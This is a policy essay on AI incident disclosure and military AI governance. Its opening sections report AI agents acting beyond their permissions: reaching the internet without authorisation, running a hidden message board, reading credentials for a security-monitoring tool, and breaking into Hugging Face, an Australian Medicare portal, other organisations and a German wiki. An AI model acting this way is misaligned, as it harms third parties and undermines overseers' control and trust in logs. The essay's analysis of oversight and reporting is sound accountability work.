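OpenAI gave notice quickly once it knew of the breach, but the worse failures came earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided that they did not need to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July, the security team made repairs after an outage, and the tests resumed. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board, and the repairs wiped it. OpenAI later dated the first message to 12 May, so some record survived elsewhere.

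OpenAI says it is setting clearer rules for when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This seems right, because staff now stop when they are in doubt. An army could use the same rule for targeting software, but a pause would be dangerous for an air-defence battery under attack, so its crew would need a slower manual mode to fall back on.

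OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is probably optimistic, since the company improved its monitors after the attack, when it knew what to look for. Axios reports that the agents had read credentials for one of OpenAI's own security-monitoring tools. Nothing suggests that they altered any logs, but investigators can't fully trust a log that the system under investigation could have edited. A second copy of the logs should go to a separate server that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to existing ones.

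OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, and they published a 91-page analysis. But it asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). Those dates cover the attack on Hugging Face but not the warnings in May and June, which a supervisor would most want an outsider to examine. Prosecutors may get further, as Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and other states have asked it to preserve documents.

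### Breaches that the victims had not noticed

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on 23 July. The company stopped all its cyber tests that day, after finding possible cases but before confirming any. By 24 July it had identified three organisations whose systems its models had entered. It sent them notices on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. Neither of the two organisations it managed to reach had noticed anything.

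The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so the evidence went unread for about three months. Once someone looked, notification took three days, including a weekend. This is Anthropic's own account, and METR's outside review was still under discussion when it was published. One of the three models stopped when it concluded that its target was real, while an older one recognised a real system and continued. Anthropic cautions against drawing much from three uncontrolled cases, and no armed force should rely on a model to stop itself.

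Britain's AI Security Institute found a similar problem in its own tests. In September 2026 it reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with some safeguards switched off, had attacked targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs. The targets were simulated, so there was no victim to warn. A rate like this is more useful to a buyer than a list of cases that a company chose to publish.

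In another case, outside researchers reported on 4 September that OpenAI agents had made about 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode publicly, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Fortune (2026) points out that no American law required the company to do so. The European Commission said it had received a report from OpenAI but would not say when.

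The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, and OpenAI has signed a code of practice that sets deadlines for doing so. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains that a provider has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm, counted from when it becomes aware. A company can therefore avoid triggering the deadlines by not looking for incidents. Reports go to the authorities, so the public may hear nothing, and the Act's defence exemption also applies to these reporting rules.

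On 16 September, OpenAI published its own voluntary framework for reporting unexpected model behaviour. Any employee can flag a case, and senior safety staff decide whether to investigate. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases have no fixed timetable, even though they include those where a third party may need to be told.

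### The Medicare breach

The Australian case shows how much delay each missing duty can cause. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June 2026 in Australia (18 June in the United States), the agent broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by the government agency Services Australia. It retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it reached patient records. OpenAI notified the agency on 10 September, 83 days after the Australian date or 84 after the American one.

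Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November.

| Interval | Length | What happened | Duty that would have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in to OpenAI's record of it, 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | A later review of old runs found it | Developers monitor agents that can reach the internet and check alerts within a day |
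| Record to notice, 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI was "validating and investigating the facts" | Warn the affected organisation within 72 hours, even with partial facts |
| Notice to first reading, 10 to 11 September | About 36 hours | The email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day | Telephone a national contact point that is staffed day and night |
| Reading to action, 11 to 15 September | 4 days | The agency confirmed the flaw before telling the cyber-intelligence agency and closing the portal | Pass on any report of an intrusion within 24 hours, confirmed or not |
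| Action to the prime minister's office, 15 to 19 September | 4 days | Officials had rated the impact as low | Send one notice to every listed office at once |

If all these duties had been in force and working, the Australian Signals Directorate, the cyber-intelligence agency, could have known by about 24 June instead of 15 September. The monitoring duty would save the most time but is the hardest to guarantee, because a monitor can miss things. Searching records afterwards is also expensive. OpenAI said in October that it was spending more than US$500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

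The 72-hour duty would be a light burden by comparison. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company should have warned those affected much sooner, and that it had learned to do so even with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, which is a reason to make the duty easy to obey. A company that expects a large fine for every report may look less carefully for failures, so the heavier penalty should be for failing to report.

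OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability". It may have gone to a security inbox because OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* lists security mailboxes among the preferred ways to report flaws in other people's software. That procedure suits a researcher who has found a flaw, but it is a poor way for a company to tell a government that the company's own agent has already entered government systems.

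A legal deadline alone would not have been enough. Before the breach, auditors found that Services Australia had sent 117 of its own 165 data-breach notices to the privacy regulator 50 or more days after learning of the incident, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. The law gave it 30 days to assess each incident. The body that receives the notices needs the power to penalise late reporting and a reason to use that power against another government agency.

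Officials also had their own interest in keeping quiet. On 18 September the agency's security chief said he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing without mutual consent. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. A short silence is sensible while a vulnerability can still be exploited, but the portal had been offline for nine days by then. If the publication date had been fixed in advance, the agency and OpenAI would have had nothing to negotiate. The government is now considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

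### How aviation investigates

Under international rules, air accident investigators work only to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board has been independent of the transport department since 1975 and decides the scope of its own investigations. Airlines and manufacturers supply experts and facts but do not write the conclusions, and courts can't admit the board's report as evidence in claims for damages. NASA runs a separate, confidential system through which pilots can report mistakes that hurt nobody.

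AI companies have copied parts of this. Anthropic describes its approach as a "blameless postmortem". OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) asks staff to report safety concerns early and lists retaliation as misconduct. But a company can only promise not to punish people itself. An Australian taskforce is considering whether the Medicare breach was a crime, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Prosecutors may use what an engineer told an internal inquiry, so an engineer who let a test continue has good reason to consult a lawyer before explaining why.

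Protecting testimony may shield someone who deserves punishment. To address this, the US Air Force holds two inquiries after a serious crash. A safety board can promise witnesses confidentiality, and commanders may not use its privileged evidence to discipline anyone. A separate accident board gathers its own evidence and writes a report for release. Holding two inquiries is slower and costs more, but it has worked for decades after crashes of secret aircraft, and an air force could use almost the same process for an autonomous weapon.

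### Inquiries into civilian harm

Military inquiries into civilian deaths are usually much weaker, partly because the command that carried out the strike often investigates it. In 2020, Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute and the Center for Civilians in Conflict reviewed 228 American investigations and found that investigators had visited the site in only 16% of them. Investigators also rarely interviewed civilian witnesses, and the danger of visiting some sites doesn't explain that.

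On 29 August 2021 an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children. The Pentagon defended the strike until reporters had visited the scene, then admitted the mistake on 17 September. An Air Force inspector general found no violation of the law of war, and nobody was disciplined.

The following year the Pentagon adopted a plan to change how it prevents and investigates such deaths. It set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to collect lessons from all commands, and Congress wrote the centre into law that December. In March 2025 the press reported that the Pentagon under Hegseth was moving to close the centre and the policy office that worked with it, and later reported deep staff cuts. Hegseth needs Congress to abolish the centre, but he can remove its staff without Congress, so legislators should ask how many analysts still work there and how many strikes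 they reviewed last year.

Targeting software makes such an office more useful. If three commands each make one mistaken strike, each may blame its own crew. Only someone who sees all three files will notice that the same software version proposed all three targets.

Investigators can stay independent despite secrecy if they have clearances and report outside the chain of command. Protecting testimony is easy, since the hearings are closed anyway. Secrecy restricts publication the most. If the army announced that a drone confuses harvesters with howitzers, an enemy would learn how to disguise howitzers, so the army can reasonably withhold that detail until engineers have fixed the fault. It can still publish the number of incidents, the deaths, the general type of system and whether the fault is fixed, since the driver's family and the enemy already know that the strike happened.

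### Who answers for the failure

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some failures of autonomous weapons, a problem others call the "responsibility gap". The designers of a weapon that learns can't foresee everything it will do, the commander can't control its choices, and punishing a machine is meaningless. He concluded that using such a weapon would be wrong.

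In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, published by a Pentagon institute in Hawaii, Filler replies that responsibility follows authority. A navy captain who was asleep when her ship hit another through negligence still loses her command, because she was responsible for building a crew that could sail safely without her. In the same way, an officer who authorises a weapon answers for what it does, and one who can't say when the weapon is reliable has not earned the right to delegate to it. On this view, any gap in responsibility comes from institutions that failed to assign it, not from the technology.

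This works well for career penalties but less well for criminal prosecution. A navy can remove a captain from command without proving intent. In criminal law, "command responsibility" means a commander's liability for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates, and a drone is not a subordinate who can commit a crime. A commander can be guilty of ordering an unlawful attack, but generally only if she acted with intent or knowledge, or recklessness in some courts. If she relied on sound tests and the drone failed in a way nobody had seen before, she has probably committed no crime, just as a gunner commits none when a hidden defect makes a shell fall short.

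The gap therefore seems real but narrow, and it existed before AI. It is widest for weapons that keep learning after release, which is another reason to freeze the model before take-off. The state can still owe compensation, because Additional Protocol I makes it responsible for everything its forces do in breach of the law. If a strike breaks no rule, the victims' families depend on voluntary payments, and a state that uses these weapons could promise them in advance.

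Filler holds developers responsible for foreseeable design faults, operators for judging the situation in front of them, commanders for authorising use, and states for the rules and institutions. He says this division clarifies responsibility, but warns that senior leaders can plead ignorance and let the blame fall on their subordinates. People in the position of the Patriot crew or the Lavender reviewers are easy to blame and often have the least time to decide.

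These views call for different records. Filler distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached its output, from accountability, which means that a person must answer for the result. Even a perfect machine log provides only traceability, so his position also requires a record of who authorised the weapon, within what limits, and which test results and warnings they had read. Sparrow's argument makes the predictions written before launch more important. If the makers and testers did not foresee anything like the failure, those predictions show that there was a gap, and the state should withdraw the weapon until somebody can predict its behaviour.

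A state can keep both kinds of record without settling the argument. It should also record what the operator's screen showed and how many seconds the operator had to act, since investigators will otherwise judge the operator by what they learned later. The developer's list of known faults and any waiver an official signed both need dates. If the howitzer drone's file contains the testers' warning about harvesters, signed by the commander, the inquiry can begin by asking her why she flew the drone at harvest time. If the testing office never passed the warning on, the inquiry should begin with that office.

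## Keeping AI to peaceful ends

An inquiry into the harvester strike would establish who knew about the fault and who flew the drone anyway, but not whether the army had any right to be fighting in that farmland. If the army had crossed a border to seize the land, the drone would have been used for aggression even with perfect software and an attentive commander.

Human control and peaceful purpose are separate demands, and a state can meet either without the other, though governments often treat them as one. An invader can put a named, well-trained officer behind every strike. A country defending itself can field a battery that acts too fast for its crew to correct. Legal reviews, realistic tests and planted errors work equally well for both armies. "Human primacy" is a rule about control, so it doesn't determine what the machine is used for. International law also separates the two questions.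 IHL binds both sides equally, whoever started the war, while the UN Charter governs whether a state may use force at all.

### Two meanings of "peaceful"

"Peaceful" can mean non-military, which excludes armed forces altogether, or non-aggressive, which excludes only unlawful attacks. Treaties contain both meanings.

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 uses a strict meaning of "peaceful". It limits the use of Antarctica to peaceful purposes and bans "any measure of a military nature", such as bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests, although soldiers may still fly in supplies for scientists. The main parties can send observers to any station at any time. The ban has lasted for more than sixty years, but it was fairly easy to accept because no state had much of a military presence there.

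The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is just as strict about the Moon and other celestial bodies. In orbit, it bans only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, and states have argued ever since about whether other activities there must be peaceful and what "peaceful" means. The United States favoured "non-aggressive", which allows spy satellites. The Soviet Union at first argued for "non-military" but was soon launching spy satellites too. In practice, states adopted the looser meaning, and armies now rely on satellites for navigation and communication. Military AI is similar, since a ban on all military use would make armed forces give up something they already depend on.

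Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In exchange they keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. The agency's standard agreement lets a state withdraw uranium from inspection to fuel a submarine, although it classes this use as non-peaceful. So "peaceful" here means roughly non-military, but the treaty forbids only nuclear weapons.

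*Nuclear Disarmament and Arms Control* rates the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons as fairly successful, but notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not bind states outside it, such as India, Israel and Pakistan. India also showed that a promise of peaceful use means little without inspection. In 1974 it exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion".

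### Which meaning governments choose

China's 2025 white paper on arms control, from the State Council Information Office, uses "peaceful" in both senses. It uses the looser one for China's own forces, saying that defence policy is defensive, that China strikes only after being attacked, and that a stronger Chinese military strengthens "the world's peaceful forces". It seems to mean civilian use when it demands that all countries be free to develop technology for peaceful purposes. Outsiders have applied the strict meaning to China's rivals. Huang, writing in the South China Morning Post in 2021, quoted an observer who called the plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines "a typical non-peaceful military exchange", a standard by which China's own nuclear submarines wouldn't be peaceful either.

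The looser meaning depends on who decides what counts as defence, and states usually decide for themselves. Russia told the UN Security Council in February 2022 that it was invading Ukraine in self-defence. China's Anti-Secession Law of 2005 authorises "non-peaceful means" against Taiwan to protect Chinese sovereignty. A war over Taiwan could therefore count as defensive under the white paper even if it was non-peaceful under that law.

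China has also taken the subject to the United Nations. The General Assembly's *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2024) is the third version of a Chinese resolution. It affirms every state's right to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes, but does not define those purposes or mention AI. It names only one abuse, the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A government that bought chips to run conventional targeting software would not clearly violate it.

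The clearest statement about purpose is *Principles on Military Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 draft from an expert group, the Defense AI and Arms Control Network. It begins by accepting AI for national defence and opposing its use for aggression. Under the draft, even defensive AI should follow a principle of "minimum and necessity". Meaningful human control is a separate item further down the list. The draft would also forbid lethal autonomous weapons, which goes further than the Chinese government does. However, it doesn't name anyone to decide whether a war is aggressive. The UN Security Council can make that finding, but each of its five permanent members can veto it.

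### One model, two customers

Software that summarises patients' notes in a hospital can also summarise intercepted calls for a military targeting cell. Arms-control specialists call such technology dual-use because it has civilian and military uses. In an experiment published in 2022, researchers at a drug company took software designed to avoid toxic molecules and made it search for them instead. In under six hours it generated 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX, though the researchers did not make any of them.

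Rules that classify products as civilian or military fail for general-purpose AI. They work for an item with few civilian uses, such as a missile's guidance head. But a model that counts tractors in satellite images for a crop insurer can count tanks with little retraining, and banning it would hurt the insurer as much as the army.

Regulating the use instead would protect the insurer, but somebody has to check what the buyer does. An end-use certificate is only the buyer's promise. Nuclear inspectors can weigh plutonium to find out whether any is missing, but that kind of check doesn't work for AI models because copying one leaves the original in place. Checking is easier when customers use the model through the maker's cloud, since the maker can see at least some of what they do. It is hardest with open models, which anyone can download and run in private.

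*Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), draws on more than 200 experts. It distinguishes between misuse, accidents and structural risks, which arise from the way AI changes societies and the balance of power. For example, chatbots' errors may accumulate until the public no longer believes a government that is trying to calm a crisis. Releasing advanced models openly could help weaker armies catch up, but restricting them could push states that feel left behind towards other threatening capabilities.

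They also asked a small group of experts to rate their concern about misuse from 0 to 5. Fourteen of 15 gave the top score to political uses such as surveillance and deception, nine of 15 gave it to cyberattacks, and only one of 14 gave it to physical attacks. The group was tiny and hand-picked, so the ratings aren't a reliable ranking of the risks. But they suggest that a peaceful-use rule limited to weapons would leave out what many specialists fear most.

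Boulanin and colleagues propose "responsible innovation" as a remedy, in which developers look for possible harms early and change their designs accordingly. They admit that this won't solve every problem and that self-regulation isn't enough. Smaller companies told them that dual use was rarely a top priority. They also define misuse too narrowly, as a use that a technology's creators did not intend and would dislike. A company that willingly sells targeting software to an invader is not misusing anything by that definition, so a state also needs rules about who may buy it.

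### Law, budgets and universities

Japan's space program shows that a limit on purpose can restrain armed forces for a long time, though this one did not survive a serious threat. In 1969 Japan's parliament resolved that the country would develop space only for peaceful purposes, which the government took to mean non-military. For decades, this kept the armed forces from having their own satellites. After North Korea fired a rocket over Japan in 1998, the government launched spy satellites under civilian management. Removing the limit still took an open vote in parliament, which passed a law in 2008 that treated "peaceful" as meaning non-aggressive.

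A state that prefers the looser meaning of "peaceful" can at least decide who judges its own wars. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 1994 that armed missions abroad need the Bundestag's approval. Legislators can still approve an unlawful war, but they have to do so in public. The rule applies whatever software the troops use.

Civilian control of budgets can stop a project before it is ready for use. After the attacks of September 2001, the Pentagon began Total Information Awareness, a research program to search huge collections of personal records for signs of terrorism. Congress ended its funding in 2003, but a classified annex allowed some of the work to continue elsewhere. In 2006 journalists reported that parts of the program had moved to a research office linked to the National Security Agency.

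Ethics rules in universities have had mixed results. Dozens of German universities have "civil clauses" that commit them to research for civilian or peaceful ends. A clause can stop a professor from accepting a weapons contract, but armies can still read her published work. Bavaria banned such clauses at its state universities in 2024, arguing that they weakened national defence.

Pressure from other scientists worked faster in South Korea. In April 2018 more than 50 AI researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a leading technical university, over a research centre it had just opened with an arms company. Within days its president promised that KAIST would not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control, and the researchers ended the boycott. He did not close the centre, and the university's defence work continued.

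### Company pledges

In 2018 Google pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks internationally accepted norms. That October it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles. But the pledge never excluded other military work, and in 2022 Google won a share of the replacement contract.

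On 4 February 2025 Google deleted its list of forbidden AI applications, which included weapons. Its executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika said that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together to support national security. Google still promises to respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, though these permit many weapons. OpenAI had dropped its general ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024.

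The argument about democracies has some merit, because a company that refuses to help any army may leave a defender worse equipped than an invader. But the argument supports selling only to particular governments for particular purposes, whereas Google dropped a rule that outsiders could check against its contracts and adopted a general standard that it applies to itself.

Even a sincere pledge does not bind customers. DJI, the Chinese company that leads the market for commercial drones, says it opposes any weaponisation of its products, but armies have used them on a massive scale in Ukraine, as Boulanin and colleagues point out. Meta's terms for its open Llama models forbade military use, but in November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted a Llama model for intelligence work. A few days later Meta allowed American defence agencies and their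 contractors to use Llama.

### Paying for peaceful uses

A state that wants useful peaceful technology has to fund it, because restrictions don't produce it. In 2020 the UN envoy for Yemen used software to consult more than 500 Yemenis at once and group their answers. This gave him views from people outside the formal talks, but it didn't produce a peace agreement.

Google DeepMind researchers reported in Science in 2024 that an AI mediator could draft statements that divided groups might agree on. British participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Arguing about public policy with strangers is much easier than negotiating with people who have shelled your town. The result therefore supports further trials, but not yet using an AI mediator in a war.

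Ceasefire monitors have more experience with technology. From 2014, international monitors in eastern Ukraine used drones and fixed cameras to record violations in places they could not safely visit. Fighters jammed the drones and shot at them, and the mission closed after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. AI could search such footage faster, but even a complete record of violations has little effect if no one punishes the violators.

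Demining is probably the best place to spend money first, because a funder can measure the land cleared and count the accidents. China's State Council Information Office says Chinese peacekeepers have removed more than 21,600 mines and unexploded munitions, but it doesn't mention AI in that work. In March 2024 Ukraine's economy ministry agreed to use Palantir software to help decide which land to clear first. Palantir also makes targeting software, the Maven Smart System. A map of cleared ground may also help an army plan an advance, so the funder should settle who can see the map before the work begins.

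### The dispute over export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. American officials describe this as a safeguard against military use. According to SIPRI (2024), they argue that any export to China could reach its defence industry, because China's strategy of military–civil fusion aims to give the armed forces the benefit of civilian advances. China calls the controls a tool of geopolitical competition. In its *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution* (2024), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs presents the peaceful-uses resolution as a way to advance both non-proliferation and peaceful use.

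Support for that resolution has grown. The UN General Assembly first adopted it in December 2021 by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. SIPRI counts 94 votes in favour in 2022 and 105 in 2024. A fourth version passed in committee at the end of October 2026, according to Yicai's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026). The full Assembly had adopted it by 4 December, according to China's state broadcaster CGTN.

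The votes reflect more than loyalty to Beijing. SIPRI finds that China appealed to older grievances among developing countries, often about Western sanctions more than about the groups that coordinate export controls. Maletta (2025) describes their complaint that export controls interfere with their right to peaceful nuclear technology. Brazil, which had recently chaired two of the groups, went from abstaining in 2022 to voting in favour in 2024. Argentina, which belongs to all four, went from abstaining to voting against.

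The American side is right that the treaties do not guarantee unconditional access to technology. The NPT and the conventions on biological and chemical weapons recognise a right to exchange technology for peaceful ends, but none obliges a state to hand any over, and all set conditions for the recipient. Western governments also cite studies in which countries with export controls trade more in high-tech goods. These studies are weak evidence that controls do no harm, because countries that trade heavily in high-tech goods have more reason to adopt controls.

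Other American conduct supports the Chinese complaint. SIPRI notes that US officials have talked about staying ahead in key technologies, which is a different aim from keeping chips out of weapons. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold in China. These were weaker chips, but if they posed a military danger, giving the government a share of the revenue would not reduce it.

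China also restricts trade. On 3 December 2024, it responded to new American chip controls by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which have both military and civilian uses. The General Assembly had adopted its resolution against undue restrictions the day before. When China sells arms, it asks buyers to certify the end use and not to pass the goods on without its consent.

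One way to judge an export control is by whether a buyer with a real civilian use could get a licence by accepting checks, as under the NPT. If no evidence could win that buyer a licence, the control denies peaceful development, whatever its purpose. The American reply is that a Chinese hospital could not refuse to hand its chips to the army. That objection is serious, but it is a reason to look for checks that would detect such a transfer before deciding that none would work.

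The export controls have probably slowed China's military AI without stopping it. Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, writes that the Chinese military has kept its access to critical foreign technology despite the controls and is rapidly closing the gap with the United States. Nobody can measure how wide the gap would be if sales had been unrestricted.

### What China and the United States do with civilian AI

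Yuan names military–civil fusion among the reasons for that progress. The military's projects include robot dogs that run on models from DeepSeek, a civilian AI company. In 2022 Xi Jinping called for faster development of "unmanned intelligent combat forces". Three years later, the State Council Information Office denied that China would join any AI arms race and said in the same sentence that it was advancing the use of AI in its armed forces. A country can do that without joining a race if a race means trying to outdo a particular rival, but Yuan describes a Chinese aim of "overtaking on a curve", with the United States as the main competitor.

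The white paper also objects to companies using commercial space activities to intervene in other countries' wars. This presumably refers to Starlink, the American satellite network that Ukrainian forces use. China's military–civil fusion relies on the same mixing of civilian and military technology, though China can reply that it serves the country's own defence and doesn't involve foreign wars.

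The United States rarely claims that its military AI is peaceful. It promises lawful and responsible use instead, so its statements and conduct conflict less. But it is inconsistent when it treats ties between China's military and civilian companies as uniquely suspect, because it has such ties too. The Pentagon has had an office for buying commercial technology since 2015, and in June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives, including one each from Meta and OpenAI, lieutenant colonels in its reserve. However, an American company can refuse a military contract and sue the government, as Anthropic did in 2026, while a Chinese law of 2017 obliges organisations to assist state intelligence work. This difference justifies closer checks on exports to China, but it doesn't mean that every civilian buyer there works for the army.

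Each government's record in space also conflicts with its words. In 2025 a UN committee voted 177 to 2, with the United States and Israel against, for a text urging states to contribute to the peaceful use of space and prevent an arms race there. Washington has long objected that the space treaty China and Russia propose contains no way to verify compliance. China supports such texts, but in 2007 it destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile and left thousands of pieces of debris in orbit. The American objection also applies to AI. *China's Expanding Arms Control Agenda and East Asian Security* (Mokry, 2026) finds that the white paper's commitments on new technologies largely lack ways to monitor compliance, prevent military misuse or respond to violations.

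## Agreeing limits between states and checking them

A government that keeps officers in charge of its own weapons is still affected by its rivals, because a faster rival leaves those officers less time to decide. Suppose two navies face each other across a strait, and each needs six minutes to confirm a contact and get a commander's approval to fire. One navy then installs software that can find and hit a ship in two minutes. The other could now lose a ship before its commander answers, which gives it a strong reason to stop requiring her approval, even if the first navy never meant to shoot first.

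The table shows how much each side gains, with A's number first. The numbers are invented.

| | B keeps human approval | B removes it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps human approval** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A removes it** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A gains one more by removing approval, and the same is true for B. Both therefore remove it and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, used that term in February 2026 for the choice governments face over military AI.

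The result depends on the payoffs. Removing approval also causes friendly fire and accidents. If these reduce the payoff of 4 to 2.5, each navy does better by keeping approval as long as the other does, and the two sides mainly need to reassure each other. The real dilemma is probably in air defence and drone swarms, where a delay of seconds matters.

### The vote in New York

In October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, where all member states discuss disarmament, adopted a resolution calling for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*, an AFP report, puts the vote at 163 in favour, five against and nine abstaining. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against. The United States had voted for a General Assembly resolution on the subject in 2024.

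The vote shows that very few states openly oppose talks. It does not oblige any state to negotiate, and a state that voted for talks has not promised to join any resulting treaty.

China abstained, along with Iran and Saudi Arabia. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told AFP that Beijing maintains a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". This ambiguity dates back to at least 2021, when Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* listed China among 40 countries that wanted new law on these weapons. China wanted the law to cover only their use, which would leave it free to develop and stockpile them.

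### The Review Conference

The parties to the CCW met in Geneva from 16 November to decide whether to open negotiations. Seven of them (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed doing so. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. The United States proposed taking five years to draft a non-binding text.

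Russia stopped the conference on its first morning by refusing to adopt the agenda. It wanted observers, who include the European Union and campaign groups, to speak only at the end of the session. No other state supported the demand, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, but under the consensus rule one objection can block the agenda. The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, moved the dispute into closed consultations. The dispute took up so much of the week that the parties never formally reviewed the convention, as they had met to do.

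The talks finished shortly before five in the morning on Saturday 21 November. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian account of the Guardian's reporting, says that diplomats accused Russia of obstructing in bad faith but thought the Americans were looking for a text everyone could accept. On the last day, the Egyptian delegation shouted at the president because the talks had excluded several non-party states.

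The parties gave the group of experts a new mandate for 2027 and 2028. Thöni explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that some delegations had refused the word "negotiate", so the experts will "elaborate" an instrument instead. In 2028 they are to recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol.

| Mandate agreed in | What the experts had to produce | Time allowed |
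|---|---|---|
| 2021 | "Possible measures" | Ten days in 2022 |
| 2023 | "A set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" | Until the end of 2026 |
| 2026 | An instrument, with a recommendation on its legal form | 2027 and 2028 |

All three mandates require consensus. The 2023 wording comes from United Nations (2025). The 2021 mandate also used "elaborate". Losing "negotiate" may matter less than it seems, because in 2019 the General Assembly told a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and that committee produced a binding treaty. The lack of any commitment to a binding instrument is more serious.

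The move from elements to an instrument is progress, but the group missed its last deadline and may miss this one too. Netherlands Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* records the chair of the experts telling delegates that states wanted the group to finish by the end of 2025 if possible. It finished in September 2026, with a text that had lost several of its stricter provisions.

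### How the parties read the result

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews. She also admitted that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. In the same report, the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and told states to find a way to deliver what 163 of them had asked for.

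Campaigners were harsher about the mandate. In the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down", and Beatrice Fihn of Lex International said it put off the problem. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch pointed out that states have agreed whole treaties in 15 months.

Russia and the United States had argued before the conference that existing law was sufficient, as The Irish Times (2026) reported in August. Russia gives up very little under the new mandate, since it can still block any text in 2028. The United States got a shorter timetable than it wanted but kept the possibility of a non-binding result. Its delegation told the conference that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that week, but the delegation still would not accept a binding treaty.

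Nakamitsu describes the procedure accurately, but the campaigners' reading is probably the better forecast. Support has grown from 40 countries in 2021 to more than 95 at this conference, according to a Stop Killer Robots count reported by Anews. But in 2021 Human Rights Watch identified the obstacle as a few states, namely Russia, the United States, India and Israel, and under a consensus rule a few states can block an agreement however many others support it.

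It is also unclear how firm the majority is. WGCU lists France and Germany among at least 50 countries that want a strict timetable for binding rules. Antena 3 groups them with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, which opposed a binding law and preferred a non-binding agreement. Both reports may be right, since a government can want a timetable for talks and still hope they produce a mild agreement. Their position matters because these countries make advanced weapons, and a treaty without them would cover far fewer of the systems that worry people.

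### Four routes to an agreement

| Route | Who is likely to join | Likely content | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus in Geneva | Possibly the main military powers | What the most reluctant party accepts | Binding on states that ratify, if the parties choose a protocol |
| A treaty through the General Assembly | A large majority, probably without the US and Russia | Stronger, since no state has a veto | Binding on states that ratify |
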